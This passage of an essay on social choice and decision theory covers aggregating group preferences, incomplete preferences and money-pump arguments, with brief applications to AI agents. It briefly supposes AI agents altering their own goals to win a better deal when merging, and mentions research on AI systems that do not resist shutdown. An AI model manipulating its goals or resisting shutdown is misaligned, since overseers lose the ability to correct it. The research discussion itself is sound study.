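The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's group can't care about fair chances. If David's weight is exactly 2/3, the group is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so by independence it is also indifferent between either pizza and a coin toss to decide between them. Diamond thought a group could reasonably prefer the toss, because it gives each member a chance of getting his favourite.

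One could describe the outcomes more finely, so that "anchovy after a fair draw" differs from plain anchovy. But if the members don't care about the draw, the group can't care about it either without violating the Pareto condition. A group that prefers the toss also has to explain why it doesn't toss again once the coin has landed. It can answer that the loser has already had a fair chance, but then its preferences depend on past agreements as well as on what can still happen. Some critics of the independence axiom think rational agents should be free to bind themselves in this way.

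A version of this objection appears in the debate about AI agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each have utility equal to the amount of cake they get. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all divisions of the cake, so even a tiny outside incentive could lead it to give everything to Bob. They could toss a coin to choose whose weight is larger, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out.

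The reply is that any sensible merger should be efficient, meaning that no other arrangement is better for one party without being worse for the other. The pairs of expected utilities that Alice and Bob can reach form a region on a graph. Lotteries between any two points reach every point on the line between them, so the region has no dents, and each point on its efficient edge (the Pareto frontier) lies on a straight line with the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives weights under which the point maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities. If utility is linear in the amount of cake, the edge is straight, so the weights don't pick out a division. If utility is the square root of the amount of cake, equal weights split the cake in half, and a weight of 2/3 on Alice gives her 80%.

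Both can gain from merging even if their utilities are linear. Suppose their joint budget will buy three cakes for one of them or one cake for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. Each expects one cake if they split the budget evenly, and one and a half if they agree in advance to spend it all on whoever turns out to be cheaper.

This reply shows only that an efficient arrangement maximizes some weighted sum in each problem, and the weights can differ from one problem to the next. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, always selects an efficient point, yet Peitler and Schlag note that its choices can't be read as those of a group whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. To get a single set of weights, Alice and Bob have to bargain once over a plan for everything that might happen and then stick to it.

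Proponents of *coalitional agency*, which models an agent as competing and cooperating subagents, doubt that Alice and Bob could do this. Each would gain by exaggerating how hard they are to supply with cake, and Bob would gain by leaving once he learned that he would get none. Letting Alice decide for both would be efficient if she kept giving Bob's utility its agreed weight, but Bob may not trust her to do so. On this view, subagents should bargain over procedures that give each a reason to cooperate honestly, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. They should also accept some inefficiency to keep a share of control.

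One possible solution for AI systems is to supervise the construction of a successor together and then hand over their resources to it. Each could check that the successor's code contained the agreed weights, but this is much harder if their goals are encoded in a neural network than if they are written out as utility functions. An agent could also change its own goals beforehand to get a better deal. So the disagreement is largely about what agents can verify and enforce. The efficiency argument is strong if they can do both easily, but otherwise both may find it too risky to agree to a weighted sum, even an efficient one.

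### Members with different beliefs

Everyone agrees on the chances in Harsanyi's lotteries. Suppose instead that David gives the home team a 90% chance of winning tonight and John gives it 10%. They consider a deal to order anchovy if the home team wins and pepperoni otherwise.

| | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Deal that depends on the match | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Fair coin toss between anchovy and pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

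Both prefer the deal, but only because each expects to get his favourite. If they agreed on the home team's chances, at most one of them would prefer the deal to the coin toss. The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, and it makes the Pareto condition less compelling here than for lotteries.

It also leads to an impossibility. Suppose the group has equal weights and adds up David's and John's expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities. If the home team wins, the sum gives David's tastes nine times the weight of John's, because David thought a win nine times as likely. If the team loses, the weights are reversed. By the ranges in the earlier table, the group ranks anchovy above pepperoni after a win and below it after a loss. But an ordinary expected utility maximizer has the same utility function whatever happens in the match. Changing the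 initial weights doesn't help unless one member gets a weight of zero, because the ratio of David's weight to John's is otherwise always 81 times as high after a win as after a loss.

Mongin proved a general result of this kind in 1995. According to Peitler and Schlag's summary, it shows that a group can't both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximize expected utility with probabilities of its own. The result assumes enough diversity among the members and excludes groups that simply copy one of them. In 1989 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish had found that if two Bayesians (agents who maximize expected utility by their own probabilities) differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only Bayesian agents that respect all the strict preferences they share are the two themselves. According to Danan and colleagues, the impossibility returns even with shared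 beliefs if members may dislike ambiguity, as the agents in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory do.

One way to avoid this problem is to weaken the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler applied it only where members agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that the group's probabilities are then a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted average of their utilities. A group that gave David's and John's probabilities equal weight would put the home team's chances at 50%. It would be indifferent between the deal and the coin toss, although both members prefer the deal.

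In 2017, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell instead kept the Pareto condition. They showed that when a machine serves two people with different beliefs, an efficient plan shifts weight towards the person whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. The calculation for the match is a small case of this. Both people accept the arrangement in advance because each expects to gain influence, though one of them will be disappointed. The machine follows a single plan throughout, but to an observer who didn't know about the bargain, its goals would seem to change as evidence came in. Keeping to the plan also requires the kind of commitment that was in doubt when Alice and Bob divided their cake.

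### Members who are themselves undecided

Members can have preferential gaps too. Danan and colleagues gave each member and the group a multi-utility representation. They found that, under a technical condition, the Pareto condition holds exactly when each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. The technical condition holds, for example, if each member's set is generated by finitely many functions. Harsanyi's theorem is the case where every set contains a single function.

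A group may be more or less decisive than its members. David and John have no gaps, but the group can still use a range of weights instead of one. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the group is the unanimity committee. If David's weight runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, every weight in the range puts pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so the group ranks all five pizzas. It still has gaps between lotteries. For example, a lottery with an 80% chance of pepperoni and a 20% chance of cheese is better than a sure anchovy pizza if David's weight is 0.4 and worse if it is 0.6. The Pareto condition permits the committee with vetoes, the single maximizer and every point on the continuum between them.

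McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, showed how much of Harsanyi's result holds without either of those axioms. With a finite population, independence and a full set of Pareto conditions, the group's preferences correspond to a sum of values assigned by the members, but the values need not be ordinary numbers. For the unanimity committee they can be pairs. David values anchovy at (3, 0) and John values it at (0, 1), which add up to (3, 1). Pepperoni comes to (2, 3). One pair is at least as good as another only if neither of its entries is lower, so the committee doesn't rank the two pizzas. In this broad sense, even a committee whose members each have a veto adds up their utilities. Harsanyi's group is a single maximizer because of the further assumption that it can weigh David's gains against John's.

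The ordinary Pareto condition also lets a group ignore its members' indecision. If twins are each torn between David's tastes and John's, the condition allows the pair to adopt John's utility function alone and prefer pepperoni to anchovy, although neither twin does. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose an additional principle: if no member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group doesn't either. Provided all the members' utility functions rank some two outcomes the same way, the principle holds exactly when every combination of functions, one from each member, has some weighted sum in the group's set. Together with the ordinary Pareto condition, it implies that if the members all have the same set of utility functions, the group has that set too, up to changes of scale. The pair must then leave pepperoni and anchovy unranked,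 as each twin does.

Real groups sometimes override their members. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows the group to prefer y to x even if every member finds x at least as good, as long as the group's utilities for the two differ by at most ε. The group's utility for every option is then within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If David and John's group never overrode them by more than 0.2, on a scale where sausage beats cheese by 4, some weighted sum of their utilities would be within 0.1 of the group's utility for every lottery. The theorem still assumes that the group has complete preferences and maximizes expected utility, so it doesn't cover a group that sometimes can't decide between two options.

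## Sequential choice: do incomplete preferences cost an agent anything?

An agent with the same preferences as David and John's committee can end up worse off after two swaps. It has a pepperoni pizza and knows from the start that the shop will let it swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. It has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, or between anchovy and mushroom, so neither swap goes against its preferences. But if it makes both, it ends up with mushroom, which it likes less than pepperoni. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this pattern the Single-Souring Money Pump (a souring is a slightly worse version of an option).

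Nobody could count on making money this way, because the agent may stop at anchovy, having only exchanged one pizza for another. Gustafsson therefore separates forcing pumps, where rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, from non-forcing ones such as the pizza pump, where no step is irrational but at least one is optional. A shortsighted agent with circular preferences faces a forcing pump, because it strictly prefers each new offer to what it holds.

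Under Bewley's inertia assumption, an agent swaps what it has only for something it prefers. A committee of John and David, each with a veto, would therefore not trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, which both like less than pepperoni. But inertia can also keep the committee from getting something better. Suppose it holds mushroom and can reach pepperoni only by first swapping for anchovy. John prefers mushroom to anchovy, so he vetoes the first swap, and they keep mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni. Looking ahead doesn't help. Both members like the two-step plan, but David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so he will veto the second swap once they hold anchovy. John can foresee this, so he still vetoes the first.

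### Four ways to plan

Whether gaps cost an agent anything therefore depends on how it plans. Decision theorists distinguish four approaches:

- Myopic choice: the agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it will ever make.
- Naive choice: the agent finds a plan with an acceptable result and takes the first step, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. It starts afresh at the next choice.
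- Sophisticated choice: the agent predicts what it will do later and takes this into account now. Reasoning back from the last choice in this way is known as backward induction.
- Resolute choice: the agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

The economist Peter Hammond discussed naive choice in 1976, and the philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in work from 1985 and 1990.

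Preferential gaps make sophisticated choice difficult because the agent can't predict which option it will choose when it has no preference between them. One cautious solution is to avoid any option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. The table shows where each approach can lead an agent that is willing to choose either option when it has a preferential gap.

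| | Pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom | Mushroom, then anchovy, then pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| Naive | Any of the three | Anchovy or pepperoni |
| Sophisticated and cautious | Pepperoni | Anchovy or pepperoni |
| Resolute | Pepperoni or anchovy | Anchovy or pepperoni |

The naive agent may plan to get anchovy, which is a good plan, and then reconsider once pepperoni is no longer available. The cautious and resolute agents never end up with mushroom.

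### Gustafsson's forcing argument

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution. Making both swaps in the first pump is irrational, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then pepperoni is no longer available and the agent has no preference between the remaining options. So the first swap is irrational, even if the agent would have stopped at anchovy, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent goes on to do.

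His forcing pump, the Precaution Money Pump, exploits this caution. Call pepperoni A and anchovy B. A fee that lowers David's and John's utility by 0.1 each turns A into A⁻ and B into B⁻, and a second fee turns A⁻ into A⁼. The fees are too small to change which topping each prefers. David still prefers anchovy with a fee to plain pepperoni (2.9 against 2), and John still prefers pepperoni with two fees to plain anchovy (2.8 against 1). The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers.

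| Node | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | Goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | A⁼ | Goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | B | Goes on to node 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ | Keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards:

- At node 4 it has no preference between B⁻ and A, so it might choose either.
- At node 3 it can have B for certain. Going on could lead to B⁻, which is worse, or to A, which is not better. It accepts B.
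- At node 2 the choice is in effect between A⁼ and B, so it might choose either.
- At node 1 it can have A⁻ for certain. Going on could lead to A⁼, which is worse, or to B, which is not better. It accepts A⁻.

The agent has paid a fee for a pizza that it could have kept for free by declining every offer. If small payments never give the agent a preference between the options, Gustafsson can add earlier rounds until the agent pays a large sum at the start.

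The argument has several premises, and the first has attracted the most criticism:

- Only options that the agent can still reach matter to whether a choice is rational. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. It is why taking B⁻ at node 4 is not irrational, even though the agent has just turned down B.
- A rational agent is cautious in the way described.
- It uses backward induction, at least at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally.
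- It never knowingly pays for something that it could have kept by walking away.
- If a gap survives a slight worsening of one option, it also survives some slight worsening of the other.
- Preferences that force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

Under the committee's veto rule, David and John would keep plain pepperoni at node 4, so if they know this, going on may seem safe. Gustafsson considers agents that are certain how they will break a tie, and he replies that his case for caution doesn't depend on what the agent expects. It requires only that choosing B⁻ at node 4 would not be irrational. To avoid his conclusion, one has to say that choosing B⁻ there would be a mistake, which conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

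Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so someone who rejects his argument for completeness can't use those pumps against an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

### Letting past options count

Elliott Thornley (2023) replies that an agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If it swaps pepperoni for anchovy, it will then refuse mushroom. In the Precaution Money Pump, it won't take B⁻ at node 4, because it turned down B at node 3. It won't take A⁼ at node 2 either, because it turned down A⁻ at node 1. Going on at node 1 can therefore lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A⁻, and A is better, so the agent goes on without paying anything.

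The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent had turned down Z, and the policy therefore ruled out a worse option, X, leaving only Y, which is worse than X. Then X and Y would both be worse than Z, and an agent with foresight would have foreseen this and taken Z. So the policy only decides between options when the agent prefers neither. By contrast, resolute choice requires an agent with circular preferences to refuse, at some point, an offer that it strictly prefers.

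In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind. He considers an agent that follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it, and asks what would be irrational about departing. Suppose the agent planned to decline everything and keep A. Its only reason for not planning to get B⁻ instead was that it could have had B. At node 4, B is gone, so its loss is a sunk cost. If the agent now takes B⁻, its mistake was turning down B at node 3. One could redescribe the outcome as "B⁻ when B was available" and say that the agent prefers A to that, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake.

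He may be right that an agent at node 4 has no reason to refuse B⁻. But an agent that reliably refuses it loses nothing. When such an agent declines B at node 3, against Gustafsson's rule of caution, it ends up with the pepperoni it started with and pays nothing. Anyone who predicts that capable AI systems will have complete preferences would have to show that these systems won't follow a policy like Thornley's, and the sunk-cost argument gives no reason to think they won't.

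### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023) developed a similar idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under the paper's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent discards any available plan that it likes less than another, along with any that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan that was not worse than a plan available at an earlier choice. For an agent holding anchovy, mushroom passes the first test but fails the second, because the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and pepperoni was available earlier.

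Petersen proved that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain that they could foresee. Their preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one leads from an option back to itself. For naive agents, the proof assumes that the probability of a chance event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, an assumption Petersen could drop for sophisticated agents. Without its backward-looking part, the rule does not protect sophisticated agents. The theorems assume a single probability for each event, so they don't directly cover Bewley's agents.

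An agent that keeps deferring to its past choices may come to behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose first that the agent knows every choice it may face. It picks a plan at the start, and an observer may then be able to predict everything it does. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, it is obvious where it is going, but it was equally free to choose the water. Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning. If the agent settles on a plan at once and then acts like a maximizer, the fact that it could have settled on a different plan is little reassurance.

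The formal bounds concern agents that discover choices they had never considered. Suppose an agent takes anchovy over pepperoni, and the shop then unexpectedly offers mushroom. The agent refuses because it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, so it acts just as if it preferred anchovy to mushroom. Petersen showed that no choices become fixed in this way if the new choices involve only familiar options. If new options appear, some choices may become fixed, but never all of them. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two from different classes, it remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. In the example, pepperoni and mushroom form one class and anchovy forms another, and the agent stays free to choose between pepperoni and anchovy.

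This guarantee holds only if there are no chance events and comparability is transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare x with y and y with z, it can compare x with z. The full pizza menu violates transitivity, because the committee can compare both pepperoni and anchovy with sausage but not with each other. Most everyday gaps violate it too. Someone who can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album would presumably still choose the egg over the album if the egg came with a million dollars. They can compare that package with the egg alone and with the album, so transitivity would imply that they can compare the egg with the album. The theorem therefore covers only gaps that remain however much an option is improved.

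The durability of preferential gaps matters to Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown. However, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to that problem carry a "high safety tax" in lost performance.

### Would the committee sign a contract?

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that David and John would do better to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose that half the time the committee holds mushroom and the shop offers anchovy, and half the time it holds anchovy and the shop offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. Before they know which situation they will face, they can agree to waive one veto or both.

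| Plan | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both waive their vetoes | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only John waives his | 3 | 1 |
| Only David waives his | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Keeping both vetoes is a dominated plan because both members do better if both waive them. In effect, the contract replaces a 50% chance of mushroom with a 50% chance of pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

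When the two situations are not equally likely, the members may need to randomize. If the committee starts with anchovy three-quarters of the time, waiving both vetoes lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Both members gain if John waives his veto outright and David waives his with probability 1/3, drawn when they sign. David's expected utility then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities exist whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, as the committee's are, so they expect such committees to become single maximizers.

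The example supports only part of this. David and John have a good reason to abandon the veto plan, but three undominated plans remain, and the committee can't rank them. Each maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Waiving both vetoes is best if David's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the same range that put anchovy between pepperoni and mushroom in the committee's ranking. If his weight is lower, the best plan is for only David to waive his veto, and if it is higher, for only John to waive his. The committee's preferences don't determine the weight, so David and John have to bargain over it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining could break down.

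They also call their argument a sketch and list several gaps. The members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, which is odd unless a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. Farsighted members would also care what they could later trade a pizza for. A pizza's trading value changes as time runs out or news arrives, so the contract would have to be a policy rather than a fixed ranking. And if David and John disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although side bets might fix this.

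Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of choosing, a veto applied without foresight. An agent that compares whole plans will discard the veto plan without needing a contract, so it has nothing to gain from one. Its preferences can still have gaps. One week it might follow the plan on which only John waives his veto, and the next week the plan on which only David does. No fixed weights make both plans best.

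But this depends on the agent not planning for both weeks together. If utilities add up over time, those two choices give David an average of 2.25 and John 1.75, while waiving both vetoes in both weeks gives them 2.5 and 2. If the agent had known about both weeks from the start, its plan would have been dominated. The more of its future an agent plans at once, the closer it has to stay to a single set of weights, although its preferences don't determine which set.

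Wentworth's own response was that real agents rarely know which trades will come up. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the committee holds mushroom, and the shop offers anchovy with some chance of a later swap to pepperoni. If that chance is 60%, taking the anchovy and then swapping to pepperoni if offered is worth 2.4 to David and 2.2 to John. Mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so a farsighted agent with their preferences accepts the anchovy. If the chance is 40%, the value to John falls to 1.8, which is less than mushroom's. The agent then has no preference, and neither choice is a dominated plan.

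A shortsighted agent with incomplete preferences will miss some gains, but it won't notice them, so it has no reason of its own to change its preferences. A designer or a training process might still change them. Thornley concedes that the agent may not object to this, since a new preference between two options it couldn't rank won't necessarily lead it to choose anything it currently likes less.
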